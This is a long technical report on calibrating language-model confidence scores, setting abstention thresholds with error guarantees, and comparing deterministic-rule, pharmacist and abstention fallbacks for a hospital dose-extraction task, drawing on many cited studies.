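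Ma and colleagues found that 50 labelled answers were often enough for a large improvement, and that harder problem sets needed fewer, probably because more of the sampled answers were wrong. Fifty random answers from Llama 3.1 8B contain about 32 errors on GSMHard but only about nine on GSM8K. Ma and colleagues suggest deliberately sampling more of the wrong answers. A team that does this has to give those answers less weight when it fits the correction, or the corrected scores will be too low.

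Corrections transferred poorly. For Llama, a correction fitted on GSM8K reduced the ECE on GSMHard by 0.209, because the model was overconfident on both. But isotonic regression fitted on GSMHard raised the ECE on GSM8K by 0.189, more than doubling it, because confident answers were usually wrong on GSMHard but not on GSM8K. Applying Qwen's GSM8K correction to Llama's answers to the same problems raised the ECE by 0.458. Qwen's scores were nearly all close to 1, so there were probably too few examples to fit a correction for the lower scores that Llama produces.

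### Correcting subgroups as well as the average

Of the hospital's 800 answers with a score of 0.95, 700 concerned adults and were 98% correct, while 100 concerned children and were 74% correct. No function of the score alone can fix this, because both groups have the same score. Multicalibration requires the score to match accuracy within each group as well as overall. For every group $G$ and every score $p$,

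$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{score} = p,\ \text{answer in } G) = p.$$

The groups may overlap, so one answer can belong to both "children" and "antibiotics". *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that finds the combination of group and score with the worst mismatch between the score and the observed accuracy, taking into account the number of answers in that combination. It changes those scores to the observed accuracy and repeats the search until every remaining mismatch is small. Each change lowers the Brier score on the labelled data.

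For the hospital, the procedure would change a score of 0.95 to 0.98 for adults and 0.74 for children. This would change the ranking and raise AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82. If the pharmacist checked every dose with a score below 0.75, they would review 300 doses and find 86 of the 100 errors, whereas before they reviewed 200 doses and found 60. The improvement comes from using the patient's age, which the token probabilities did not reflect.

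The gain over ordinary rescaling can be small. Detommaso and colleagues tested four older models on exam questions from 16 fields and measured the average squared gap between score and accuracy. The table below also gives approximate square roots, which are easier to read as a typical gap.

| Field | Uncorrected | Rescaled without groups | Multicalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.062 (25 points) | 0.007 (8 points) | 0.006 (8 points) |
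| Law | 0.126 (36 points) | 0.010 (10 points) | 0.009 (9 points) |

The models were evidently overconfident or underconfident in much the same way in both fields, so a formula with two numbers was enough for nearly all of the correction. A basic version of multicalibration did worse than plain rescaling on these questions (a Brier score of 0.252 against 0.228) because it fitted chance patterns in small groups. The version in the table avoids this by correcting larger groups and stopping when it no longer improves results on a separate set of labels.

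The choice of groups therefore matters a great deal. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) added groups based on the model's written reasoning, such as whether it considered several plausible answers. One example covers Qwen3 8B's answers to computer security questions that scored between 0.70 and 0.80 after multicalibration by topic. Their average confidence, 76.1%, was close to their accuracy, 74.7%. But accuracy was only 50.0% for answers whose reasoning had considered several options, and 90.6% for the others. Across four question sets, adding such groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5% to 15.0% compared with using topics alone. The method requires access to the reasoning and a second model to sort it into groups.

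*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025), a paper largely from Meta, gives reasons why companies have made little use of multicalibration. Engineers struggle to specify the groups by hand, existing methods do not scale well, and the correction can harm other measures of performance. A hospital has an advantage in specifying groups, since its staff can probably name the patients they worry about most.

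### Training a predictor of correctness

With more labels, a team can train a model to predict which answers are correct. The predictor can use the question, the source document or the language model's internal activations, so it can improve the ranking as well as calibration. In *Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2025) nudge the internal state behind each token in the direction that makes that token less probable. They then train a small classifier to predict correctness from how easily the output changes. On average across four open models and three versions of a broad exam, the method raised AUROC by six percentage points over the strongest earlier method and cut ECE by about 55%.

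It is less clear what such a predictor learns. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They trained each of ten open models to predict its own accuracy on a multiple-choice question before answering it, where accuracy means the probability the model gives to the correct option. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, and the test topics did not appear in training. The correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy rose from 0.04 before training to 0.73 afterwards.

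The researchers then compared the predictions with the consistency of the model's answers. They measured consistency with the same formula as first-token confidence, but applied it to the answer options instead of the 100 most probable tokens.

Suppose a model assigns probability 0.97 to one wrong option and 0.01 to each of the other three. Its accuracy on the question is 0.01, but its consistency is 0.88. A predictor would give a low score if it had learned to recognise errors, but a high score if it had learned to estimate the model's certainty.

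On questions close to the training data, the predictions followed accuracy. For Qwen3.5 9B, trained and tested on arithmetic, they had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On unfamiliar medical topics, the same model's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency, even though its training had used other medical questions. On many of these questions, the model kept choosing the same wrong option and still predicted success. When Yax and colleagues tested predictors trained on arithmetic on science or medicine, the predictions also followed consistency more closely than accuracy. All the models were small and answered without reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently. But if the pattern holds, a predictor used outside its training domain approximates self-consistency with less computation, and it misses the errors that a model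 makes every time.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, trained reasoning models to state their confidence twice, before and after working on a problem. The first number is rewarded for matching the share of attempts that succeed, and the second for matching whether the answer is correct. Each reward is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated confidence and its target. Unlike a reward for correct answers alone, this encourages the model to state honest probabilities. In the example of the illegible dose, which is 50 mg in 60% of letters, a model that always writes 50 mg gets the highest average reward by stating 0.6.

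Finlay and colleagues trained the models only on mathematics. The table shows how the later confidence changed after this training, on held-out mathematics problems and on three other sets: GPQA (difficult science questions), TriviaQA and SimpleQA (obscure facts).

| Question set | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
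| GPQA | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| TriviaQA | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| SimpleQA | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every question set, which is encouraging because the method used no labels from three of them. The ranking improved less consistently. On GPQA, the smaller model's scores became far less overconfident but separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before. On SimpleQA, where both models got only about 5% of the questions right, ECE improved but was still poor. The mathematics results may be slightly inflated because Finlay and colleagues used the same problems to decide which stage of training to keep.

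A detector that reads the source document can fail just as badly in a new domain. Chundru and Biswas trained theirs on 21,000 examples from HaluEval, whose errors are manufactured. Its AUROC was 0.977 on HaluEval but 0.515 on SciFact, a set of scientific claims paired with research abstracts, where it labelled nearly every claim a hallucination. The detector may also have learned to rely on features of HaluEval's false answers instead of comparing them with the source. When Chundru and Biswas removed the source text from the question-answering examples, it still recognised most of the false answers, and its F1 fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

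Labels from the new domain helped, but the choice of starting model mattered more. Further training on 484 labelled claims raised the HaluEval detector's AUROC to only 0.610. PubMedBERT, which was originally trained on biomedical papers, reached 0.808 with the same labels. The test set had just 106 claims, so PubMedBERT's true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.72 to 0.90. The gap between the two models is still large enough to suggest that a hospital should start from a model already trained on medical text.

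### A threshold with a limit on errors

Conformal prediction uses labelled cases to attach a statistical guarantee to a model's output, whether or not the model's scores are calibrated. The usual form produces a set of answers, for example three possible diagnoses, that contains the right one in at least 90% of cases. A set of answers is little use to a hospital that needs one dose per database entry. The hospital needs a limit on the error rate among the answers its system accepts, which *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes from the usual guarantee.

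To find a suitable threshold, a program starts with the highest-scoring labelled answers and gradually lowers the threshold while the error rate stays below the limit $\alpha$. Because the labelled sample may be a lucky one, the program should add a safety margin. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives a simple version. If $n$ labelled answers lie above the threshold and a share $\hat r$ of them are wrong, the threshold is acceptable if

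$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}} \le \alpha,$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance that the true error rate exceeds the limit anyway. The hospital has 800 answers with a score of 0.95, and 5% of them are wrong. With $\delta = 0.1$, the margin is 4.3 percentage points, so the hospital could promise an error rate of at most 9.3%. The formula is cautious, and an exact calculation for answers that are simply right or wrong gives about 6%. With only 50 accepted answers, the simple margin would be 17 points.

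Even a perfect score has to withhold some answers if the model is wrong more often than the limit allows. If a share $\mu$ of all answers are wrong, the system must withhold at least

$$\frac{\mu - \alpha}{1 - \alpha}.$$

For the hospital, with 10% wrong answers and a limit of 5%, a perfect ranking would still have to withhold 5.3% of answers. Its actual score has to withhold 20% because it ranks answers imperfectly. A team can calculate the minimum before building anything. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and limit, with limits of up to 20%, and could certify a threshold in only 80 of them, even with the best of three safety margins. In most of the others, the models made too many errors.

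The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the labelled and future cases could be shuffled together without changing their statistical pattern. In practice, new letters have to come from the same sources in the same mix. When Kotte carried thresholds from one dataset to another where the model's error rate was above the limit, the error rate among accepted answers exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 transfers.

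The guarantee also holds only on average across all accepted doses. The hospital could meet a 5% limit overall while 26% of the accepted doses for children were wrong. Some versions are weaker and guarantee only that the error rate will stay below the limit when averaged over many possible labelled samples. A hospital has only one sample, and if that sample produces a threshold that is too low, the threshold will stay too low until someone refits it.

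Kim, Foty and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Verification of Large Language Model Extractions in EHR Data*, applied the method to 10,000 clinical visits from 898 practices using three record systems. Language models extracted medical facts from the notes, a judging model checked them, and a threshold on the confidence score determined which were accepted. The researchers conclude that the method can keep the expected share of accepted but incorrect facts below a limit set in advance. The study tests the method at a realistic scale, but the limit applies to errors as the judging model labels them, so a fluent error that it labels correct is not counted.

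In a later paper, *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains*, two of the same researchers (Shrestha and Kim, 2026) used span probability to filter facts that GPT-4.1 had extracted from 1,000 US drug labels. According to a judging model, 2.3% of the roughly 110,000 facts were wrong. This was below the 5% error limit, so with a single threshold the system accepted every fact. But about a quarter of the facts from the sections on use in children were wrong, and these sections supplied about a fifth of the errors despite containing less than 2% of the facts. With a separate threshold for each type of section, the system rejected every fact about use in children and 60% of those about drug interactions.

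Shrestha and Kim set a limit of 10% on the share of accepted facts that could be wrong, but on 100 radiology reports that physicians had annotated, 12.4% of the facts accepted from GPT-4.1 and 13.0% of those from Llama 4 Maverick were wrong. They had chosen the lowest threshold that met the limit on the labelled half of the data, without a safety margin, which tends to favour thresholds that did well by luck. The system rejected 59% of the facts from GPT-4.1 and 20% of those from Llama. With a limit of 5%, it rejected every fact from both models.

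### What a team needs

Labels have to come from the team's own documents. GPT-4.1's scores were too low on most sections of the drug labels and too high on the radiology reports, so a correction that fixed one would have made the other worse. The labelled sample should also match the usual mix of cases. If a judging model supplies the labels, experts should check some of them.

The number of labels needed depends mostly on how many errors they contain. Fifty random answers from a model that is right 90% of the time include about five errors. Fifty labels may be enough to choose a temperature, but they are far too few for isotonic regression or for a separate threshold for children. Several hundred would be a more sensible start, with some set aside to test the result. Training a small detector takes many more unless it starts from a suitable model. Chundru and Biswas's detector was useless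 with 2,100 HaluEval examples and only moderately good with 5,300.

A team should refit its correction whenever it changes the model, the prompt or the kind of document, and it needs fresh labels to detect changes that nobody announced. Kotte also tested a monitor that kept receiving the correct label for every case. It certified none of the 16 transfers, but let through 65% to 97% of answers where the limit was achievable. A hospital won't have a label for every dose, and its pharmacist normally sees only the low-scoring ones, so the hospital can't use those checks to measure errors among the accepted doses. If the pharmacist also checked 30 randomly chosen accepted doses a week, a rise in the error rate from 5% to 10% would probably become clear within about two months.

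## Why hand doubtful cases to deterministic rules?

A hospital that withholds doses with low confidence scores still needs another way to obtain them. One proposal is to hand these cases to deterministic rules, meaning explicit program logic that always gives the same output for the same input. For example, a program could search the referral letter for the drug's name followed by a number and "mg". Such rules need little computing power and are easy to inspect, but they reduce errors only if they are right more often than the model on the low-scoring cases.

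### Who proposes it

Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, recommends "rule-based fallbacks" for answers flagged by a validator, a confidence threshold or a user. The system then refuses to answer, passes the request to a person or asks the user for clarification. These fixed policies handle a doubtful question without working out the answer. Cossio lists programs that compute something, such as a calculator that checks a model's arithmetic, as a separate safeguard.

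Cossio argues for outside safeguards partly from a theorem that, for any computable language model, there is some computable set of correct answers the model will get wrong. The proof builds those answers to contradict the model's outputs. A rule program is also computable, so the same construction works against it. The theorem therefore gives no reason to prefer rules, and the case for them has to rest on how they fail in practice.

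Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe a design for extracting data from loan applications and contracts at the Canadian bank CIBC. It has three tiers:

- The model tier looks for signs of uncertainty, using rescaled confidence, entropy and agreement between repeated answers.
- The context tier looks for fields that don't fit the extraction task, and revises the prompt.
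- The data tier compares extracted names and values with structured databases.

Errors that remain after one tier go to the next tier or to a person. The databases provide a deterministic check, but no rule-based program takes over the extraction. Pesaranghader and Li say that one benefit is a reduction in hallucinations, but they report no measurements.

The clearest example of rules replacing a model's output is the Android word game described in *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026), in which a small language model on the phone writes three hints about a hidden word. If the model fails, the program supplies template hints, such as that the word is something people know or that it has five letters. These hints are dull, but they keep the game playable even if the model never produces a usable response. However, the program uses them only when the model fails outright, not when its confidence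 is low, so a fluent but misleading hint would still reach the player.

### The case for rules

The most obvious advantage of deterministic rules is that their output is repeatable. A rule extracts the same dose from the same letter every time. A language model may not, even if the software always picks the most probable token, because parallel computation on graphics processors introduces small variations (*Grounded Inference*, 2026). If two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny variation can change which one comes first.

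Rules also make decisions easier to explain afterwards. *A decision-basis contract for auditable LLM-assisted medical billing verification* (2026) describes a billing check in which the rule layer records a code for every finding, for example that a bill exceeds the maximum count for an item or combines items that exclude each other. A clerk who disputes the result can see which rule produced it. Regulators have authorised many medical devices based on machine learning, so *RuleChef* (2026), which presents a system that learns rules from examples, goes too far when it argues that nobody can certify a prediction in medicine, law or finance unless it can be traced to an explicit pattern. But a traceable rule still helps when someone challenges a single decision.

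Developers can also list a rule's errors and fix them. Suppose the hospital's program mistakes the concentration "50 mg/ml" for a dose of 50 mg. Because it will make this mistake in every letter with that pattern, a developer can find the affected letters, correct the rule and rerun the program on old letters to check that nothing else has changed. The drawback is that the program will misread every such letter until someone notices.

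*Blueprint First, Model Second* (2025) describes software maintenance workflows in which fixed code controls the steps and a model only makes suggestions. When the developers removed one of the checks, the workflow attributed an empty dataset to a nonexistent memory leak. The paper concludes that the fixed structure made failures easier to debug but did not make the model more accurate.

The strongest argument for deterministic rules is that they need not depend on the model's assessment of itself. In an example from *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026), GPT-4 writes plans for a robot that stacks blocks. A separate program, which uses no confidence score, approves a plan only if it obeys the rules of the task and reaches the goal. The robot therefore never carries out an invalid plan, however often GPT-4 proposes one.

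Running the rules only when confidence is low gives up much of this independence. If the model writes the wrong dose with a score of 0.99, the rules never run. It also makes the output less repeatable, because a small variation in a score near the threshold can change whether the model or the rules supply the dose.

### Setting the threshold from costs

Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs $c_e$ and handing a case over costs $c_h$. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, accepting it costs $(1-p)\,c_e$ on average. Accepting is cheaper than handing over if $(1-p)\,c_e < c_h$, which gives

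$$p > 1 - \frac{c_h}{c_e}.$$

This is Chow's rule, named after a 1970 paper. If a wrong dose is 20 times as bad as a pharmacist's check, the threshold is 1 − 1/20 = 0.95. The hospital's 800 answers with a score of 0.95 are exactly at the threshold, since their 40 errors are as bad as checking all 800. The 200 answers with a score of 0.70 are well below it. Their 60 errors are as bad as 1,200 checks, and checking all the answers would take only 200.

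*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule more generally, allowing costs to differ from case to case. If a wrong dose for a child costs 100 instead of 20, the threshold for children rises to 0.99. For a vitamin tablet where an error costs 2, the threshold falls to 0.50. A single threshold for all drugs would probably send the pharmacist too many vitamins and too few children's doses.

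The scoring rule that Kalai and colleagues proposed for tests follows the same logic. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tests open language models with this rule at a threshold of 75%, where a mistake loses 3 points. Declining scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a mistake scores 4 less, so Chow's rule also gives 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. A model told to follow such a rule may decline often without applying the stated threshold, which is a reason to apply the threshold in a program instead.

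*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) notes that Chow's rule is optimal only if the probability of being right is known exactly, which never happens in practice. A confidence score is only an estimate of that probability. Suppose the hospital's model gives each of 100 doses a score of 0.96, but only 80 are right. Going by the score, the hospital would expect four errors, costing 80, and would accept all the doses because checking them costs 100. In fact there are 20 errors, which cost 400, four times as much as checking.

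The hospital does not need accurate probabilities everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) shows that the decision to accept an answer depends only on whether its probability is above or below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The hospital therefore needs labelled answers mainly to find the score above which each dose is at least 95% likely to be right. If no score meets that standard, it should accept none of the answers.

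### Rules that answer when the score is low

In the most literal version of the proposal, the model first extracts a dose and a program computes its span probability. If the probability is above the threshold, the program enters the dose in the database. Otherwise it discards the dose and runs the pattern search on the letter.

The programming language in *Turn* (2026) has a built-in operator for handing doubtful cases to a fixed rule. In its running example, a model acts as an analyst, and if its confidence is below 0.7, the program replaces its verdict with "FAIR". The replacement is instant and always in the right format, but it doesn't depend on the details of the case, so it is right only when "FAIR" happens to be the correct verdict.

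The operator also sets the confidence to 0.5 by default if the provider returns neither log-probabilities nor another confidence value. A program with a threshold of 0.7 would then replace every verdict. Several leading models no longer return log-probabilities, so a developer who switched to one of them could end up with a program that never uses the model's answer.

Commercial decision models such as Jev make this kind of threshold easy to apply. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested such interfaces on the same questions in several languages. Even with a separate threshold for each language, fitted so that 5% of accepted answers were wrong, the share of answers accepted was 17 to 19 percentage points higher in English than the average for the other languages. In a multilingual hospital, the fallback would therefore handle a larger share of non-English letters than of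 English ones, and the quality of its rules would matter most in those other languages.

Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle (2026) reject this design in *Hybrid AI Patterns*, which catalogues thirteen ways to combine language models with rules. They write that "the gate must never be the model's own confidence". They would instead hand over a case when the rules reach no conclusion, when sources conflict, or on the basis of a precision measured for that model and task. The prohibition seems too broad. A threshold fitted to a hospital's own labelled letters is a kind of measured precision, and they report no experiment that compares the two. Their warning does apply to a threshold, such as 0.7, that someone picked without labels.

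### Rules that check every output

Here the model extracts a dose and copies the sentence it came from. A program then tests every answer, whatever its score. It might check that the sentence occurs in the letter, that the dose occurs in the sentence, and that the dose is below the maximum for that drug. If any test fails, the program holds the dose back.

This design can catch errors that a confidence score misses. If the letter lists 25 mg and the model writes 50 mg with a probability of 0.99, the search for "50 mg" in the copied sentence fails. But if the letter also lists 50 mg of another prescribed drug and the model copies that sentence, all three tests may pass. Handschuh and colleagues say that a plausible wrong value can pass every such test and needs a second reader. More generally, rules cover only the failures that the people who wrote them foresaw.

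A check also needs a procedure for handling replies that fail it. *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) combines a check with a fallback that computes an answer. After a power cut, language models propose which parts of the grid to reconnect. If a reply is missing, is malformed or names an action that isn't on the list of candidates, a program selects the plan that scores highest on a fixed formula, whose weights the operator can set. Every final action, whether from a model or the formula, must still pass a calculation that checks whether the grid can carry the load.

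When several checks disagree, the system can take the strictest result. Handschuh and colleagues give the example of a payment desk that can release, hold or block a payment. Rules check the amount and the recipient, while a model checks the stated purpose for signs of fraud. Either can make the outcome stricter, but neither can relax it, and a model that fails to reply counts as "hold". The researchers advise against taking the strictest result where it is itself harmful, such as withholding an emergency call. Withholding a dose of insulin would raise the same problem.

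### Rules that answer first

A program can also apply the rules to every letter first, accepting a dose only when exactly one pattern matches. The model then handles the remaining letters, and its answers may go to a pharmacist. The model's confidence does not affect which letters it receives.

Handschuh and colleagues give an example with three applicants to a master's programme. The rules admit one and reject another, but they don't settle the case of the third, who has a degree from the University of Bologna and an English test result. A model then assesses the third file, but its assessment is only a note for the admissions officer, who makes the decision. If similar cases keep coming up, someone can turn the answer into a new rule, so over time fewer cases need the model.

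*text2ql* (2026) applies the same order to database queries written in ordinary language. A rule-based parser translates the question and scores its own translation. If the score is at least 0.75, the system returns the query within about five milliseconds, without calling a language model. Otherwise it calls one and checks that the reply fits the database's structure. If the check fails, the system returns the parser's translation.

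Using deterministic rules avoids the model's overconfidence, but the rules produce a score that also needs testing. The parser's score is a sum of fixed amounts, starting at 0.30 and losing 0.05 for each validation problem, so a score of 0.75 does not mean that the query has a 75% chance of being right. When the model's reply fails the check, the user receives a translation that the parser had scored as doubtful.

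### A model that reads and rules that decide

In the remaining design, the model never produces the final answer. Suppose a child's dose depends on body weight. The model extracts the drug and the weight from the letter, and a program looks up the milligrams per kilogram and multiplies by the weight, so the model can't get the multiplication wrong.

*Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) uses this division to price travel orders. Language models extract information and choose among listed options, a deterministic engine does all the calculations, and staff can override the result at three levels. The paper states that this eliminates numeric hallucination. It does eliminate arithmetic errors, but a model can still misread a number. If it reads a child's weight as 50 kg instead of 15 kg, a program that prescribes 10 mg per kilogram will return 500 mg instead of 150 mg,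 and the log will show a correct calculation. A span probability on the extracted weight is still useful here as a confidence score.

Oliveira arrived at the same division by trial and error. At first, the model in the word game chose the word, its category and its difficulty, and wrote five hints. Between 30% and 50% of the early words had the wrong number of letters, and stricter prompts reduced this only to 10–15%. Oliveira then took the words from prepared lists, which eliminated the problem and left the model to write only three hints. Giving a model fewer fields to fill also makes a fully correct output more likely. If each field is right 85% of the time, independently of the others, a seven-field record is fully correct 32% of the time and a two-field record 72% of the time.

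A model can also help write the rules. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses one to draft eligibility rules from British nationality law and official guidance, then applies them to each applicant with ordinary code. Every rule carries a reference to the clause it came from, so an official can trace a refusal back to the law. But if the model gives no valid reference, the system looks for the passage closest in meaning, which may not be the one the rule was based on. A mistake in a rule would also affect every applicant the rule applies to, so someone should check the rules before they are used.

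### How many errors remain?

For a system that hands low-scoring cases to rules, the total error rate is easy to calculate. Let $\kappa$ be the coverage, $r$ the error rate among the accepted answers and $e$ the rules' error rate on the cases they receive. Then

$$\text{total error} = \kappa\, r + (1-\kappa)\, e.$$

In the hospital's test of 1,000 letters, the model's 800 high-scoring answers contained 40 errors and its 200 low-scoring answers contained 60. Handing the 200 low-scoring cases to rules reduces errors only if the rules are right on more than 70% of them, which is the model's own accuracy on those cases. Rules that are right on 85% would make 30 errors and cut the total from 100 to 70, while rules that are right on 60% would make 80 errors and raise the total to 120. Even perfect rules would leave the 40 errors among the high-scoring answers.

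Chow's rule gives the same result once it includes the fallback's mistakes. If the rules are right with probability $a$ and cost $c_f$ to run, handing a case over costs $c_f + (1-a)\,c_e$ on average. Accepting the model's answer is then cheaper if

$$p > a - \frac{c_f}{c_e}.$$

If the rules are free to run, the threshold is their accuracy on that kind of case. Rules that are right 85% of the time should replace an answer with a 70% chance of being right, but rules that are right 60% of the time should not.

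The rules need to be accurate on the cases they receive, and their accuracy there may be far below their overall accuracy. Suppose the hospital tests its rules on all 1,000 letters and they are right on 900, as many as the model. They could still be right on 780 of the 800 letters where the model is confident and only 120 of the other 200. With 60% accuracy on those 200 letters, using the rules as a fallback would add 20 errors.

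This pattern is quite likely, because unusual wording or a smudged scan can cause both the model and the rules to fail. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), a study of how to extract factual statements from criminal court opinions, found that rules alone were not enough because nobody could list every possible wording, so it used language models to handle the variation the rules had missed. Sending a model's most doubtful cases back to rules may therefore give the rules the wording they handle worst. *RuleChef* records each rule's precision on held-out examples, which is a useful start, but a hospital would need to measure it again on the low-scoring letters.

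Checking every output can reduce the confident errors among accepted doses, which better fallback rules would leave unchanged. If a check on the 800 accepted doses caught half of the 40 confident errors, and someone corrected them, it would prevent 20 errors, as many as raising the fallback rules' accuracy from 85% to 95%.

### Human review and plain abstention

The table compares several fallbacks, including rules, for the hospital's 200 low-scoring doses, with a cost of 20 per error and 1 per check. It assumes that rules cost nothing to run and that the pharmacist corrects every error in the doses they check. In the mixed version, the rules supply the dose only for the 120 letters where a single pattern matches, and they get three wrong. The pharmacist checks the other 80.

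| Fallback | Errors in the database | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| None (keep the model's answers) | 100 | 2,000 |
| Rules, 60% right | 120 | 2,400 |
| Rules, 85% right | 70 | 1,400 |
| Pharmacist | 40 | 1,000 |
| Rules for 120, pharmacist for 80 | 43 | 940 |
| Plain abstention | 40 | 800, plus the cost of 200 missing doses |

At these costs, the pharmacist is a better fallback than rules that answer every case, unless the rules are right at least 95% of the time. The mixed version is slightly cheaper because the rules take only the cases that suit them. A real pharmacist will miss some errors, especially if they see the model's answer before reading the letter. Cossio discusses automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. One way to reduce it is to have the pharmacist read the letter before seeing the suggested dose.

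Plain abstention leaves the field empty. It beats the 85% rules if the penalty for a missing dose is below 3, and the pharmacist if it is below 1. In a hospital the penalty is unlikely to be below 1, because someone has to find the dose eventually and the patient may be waiting. Abstention makes more sense when the user can easily look elsewhere, for example when a chatbot declines a general question about a drug. It also has an advantage over weak rules, because an empty field is visible while a wrong dose from a rule looks like a right one. A hospital that uses rules should therefore record which doses came from them.

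Deterministic rules make most sense as a fallback when no person can respond in time. A player whose phone is offline can't wait for someone to write a hint, and an operator restoring power needs a workable plan quickly. Rules also suit cases with a safe default, such as holding a suspicious payment until the next morning. The argument for letting rules answer alone is much weaker when a person can check the answer soon, as when a pharmacist can check a dose within the hour.

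## How well does falling back to rules work?

Researchers have measured large gains from adding rules to language models, but mostly in systems where the rules check every output or make the final decision. There is much less evidence on handing only low-confidence cases to rules, and no published study seems to isolate the benefit of doing this in live use. Rules work best when they cover the whole task, and several of the most impressive results come from test sets that guarantee this coverage.

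### Fallbacks triggered by confidence

The closest match to the proposal is *An Agentic LLM Framework for Autonomous Surgical Continuum Monitoring*, a design for monitoring heart and lung patients before, during and after surgery. Each of its six language-model agents must output a confidence score between 0 and 1, and fixed thresholds determine when a rule-based program takes over. If an agent leaves out the score, the software sets it to 0 and a person must review the case.

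The paper treats the stated confidence scores as uncalibrated and rescales them with Platt scaling and isotonic regression, using data from 94 patients. That is a small sample for isotonic regression, especially if few of the outputs were wrong. The thresholds determine when the rules take over, but they don't show that the rules are right more often than the agent in those cases.

*Fanar-Sadiq* (2026) describes a system that answers questions about Islam. A language model first classifies each question to decide which tool should handle it. If the model's confidence is below 0.5 or its reply is malformed, a simpler classifier takes over and compares the question with stored examples of each type. The combined classifier was right on 90.1% of questions, compared with 89.3% for GPT-5 and 89.7% for Gemini. Measuring the fallback's effect would require comparing the same classifier with and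 without it. The fallback is also hardly a set of rules, since it works by measuring similarity in meaning.

Jia, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Clues*, combined language models with a ranker that only counts words. GPT-4o first picks out five findings from a description of a patient, such as "double vision" and "drooping eyelid". The ranker then looks up how often each finding appears near each candidate diagnosis in a huge collection of text. For a diagnosis $d$ and findings $x_1, \dots, x_k$, the score is

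$$S_d = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log\big(C(d,x_i)+0.001\big) - (k-1)\log\big(C(d)+0.001\big),$$

where $C(d,x_i)$ is the number of times the diagnosis and the finding occur together and $C(d)$ is the number of times the diagnosis occurs at all. The second term stops common diagnoses from winning just because they appear everywhere. The ranker is a statistical method and not a set of rules, but it shares some of their advantages: it is easy to inspect and always gives the same score for the same findings.

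On 719 licensing questions with five options each, the ranker answered 44.5% correctly, the language model LLaMA 65B 47.0%, and a combination of the two 50.8%, about 27 questions more than LLaMA alone. With a smaller model, OLMo 7B, the combination reached 47.3%, only four questions more than the ranker alone. The combination doesn't use LLaMA's confidence. It overrules LLaMA depending on where the ranker places LLaMA's answer. Jia and colleagues also tried a confidence threshold, but they applied it to the ranker's certainty.

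The results for OLMo show how much a good trigger could add. Both methods were right on 24.8% of the questions and exactly one was right on another 41.2%. A perfect trigger, which always chose the right method when there was one, would therefore have reached 66%. The ranker and the model often failed on different questions, as a fallback requires, but the combination captured almost none of the possible gain. (Some of that gain was never available, since with five options many of the correct answers must have been lucky guesses.)

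These models are also very weak by current standards. GPT-4o answered 89% of licensing questions correctly in the test by Bentegeac and colleagues. A fallback that is right less than half the time could help a model like GPT-4o only on the few questions where the model is even less accurate.

### Rules first, with a model as the fallback

Several studies test the opposite order, in which rules handle most cases and a model takes the rest. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests this on appeals about liability for damaged parcels at a large Chinese logistics company. A Python program of about 1,200 lines applies the company's rules in a fixed order and approves any appeal that no rule settles. The researchers sent these appeals, between 13% and 20% of the total, to Claude Opus 4.6 instead.

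| Test set | Approve everything | Rules, then default approval | Rules, then model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used to develop the rules (993 appeals) | 74.6% | 79.6% | 78.6% |
| Held out (1,462) | 76.6% | 77.3% | 74.4% |
| Most recent week (894) | 74.6% | 76.8% | 72.5% |

The model lowered accuracy on all three sets. Dividing each loss by the share of appeals affected shows that, on the cases it received, the model was right about 8, 19 and 22 percentage points less often than automatic approval. It tended to reject appeals, although the company approves about three quarters of them. The figures for the most recent week are not fully consistent. Replacing an automatic approval can lower accuracy only by creating a wrongful rejection, but the paper reports 10 more wrongful rejections and about 38 fewer correct decisions.

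On the held-out appeals, the rules themselves were only 0.7 percentage points more accurate than approving everything. Their main benefit is catching appeals that should fail, but they caught only 29% of those.

Zha and colleagues also considered sending the model only the cases where the rule program's confidence was low. On a separate set of 139 appeals, the program had marked 70% of its correct decisions as high confidence, but also 64% of its wrong ones. Treating confidence as either "high" or "not high" gives an AUROC of 0.53. They concluded that the program's confidence could not be used to decide which cases to send to the model. This finding is about a rule program's confidence ratings, so it is not evidence against token probabilities.

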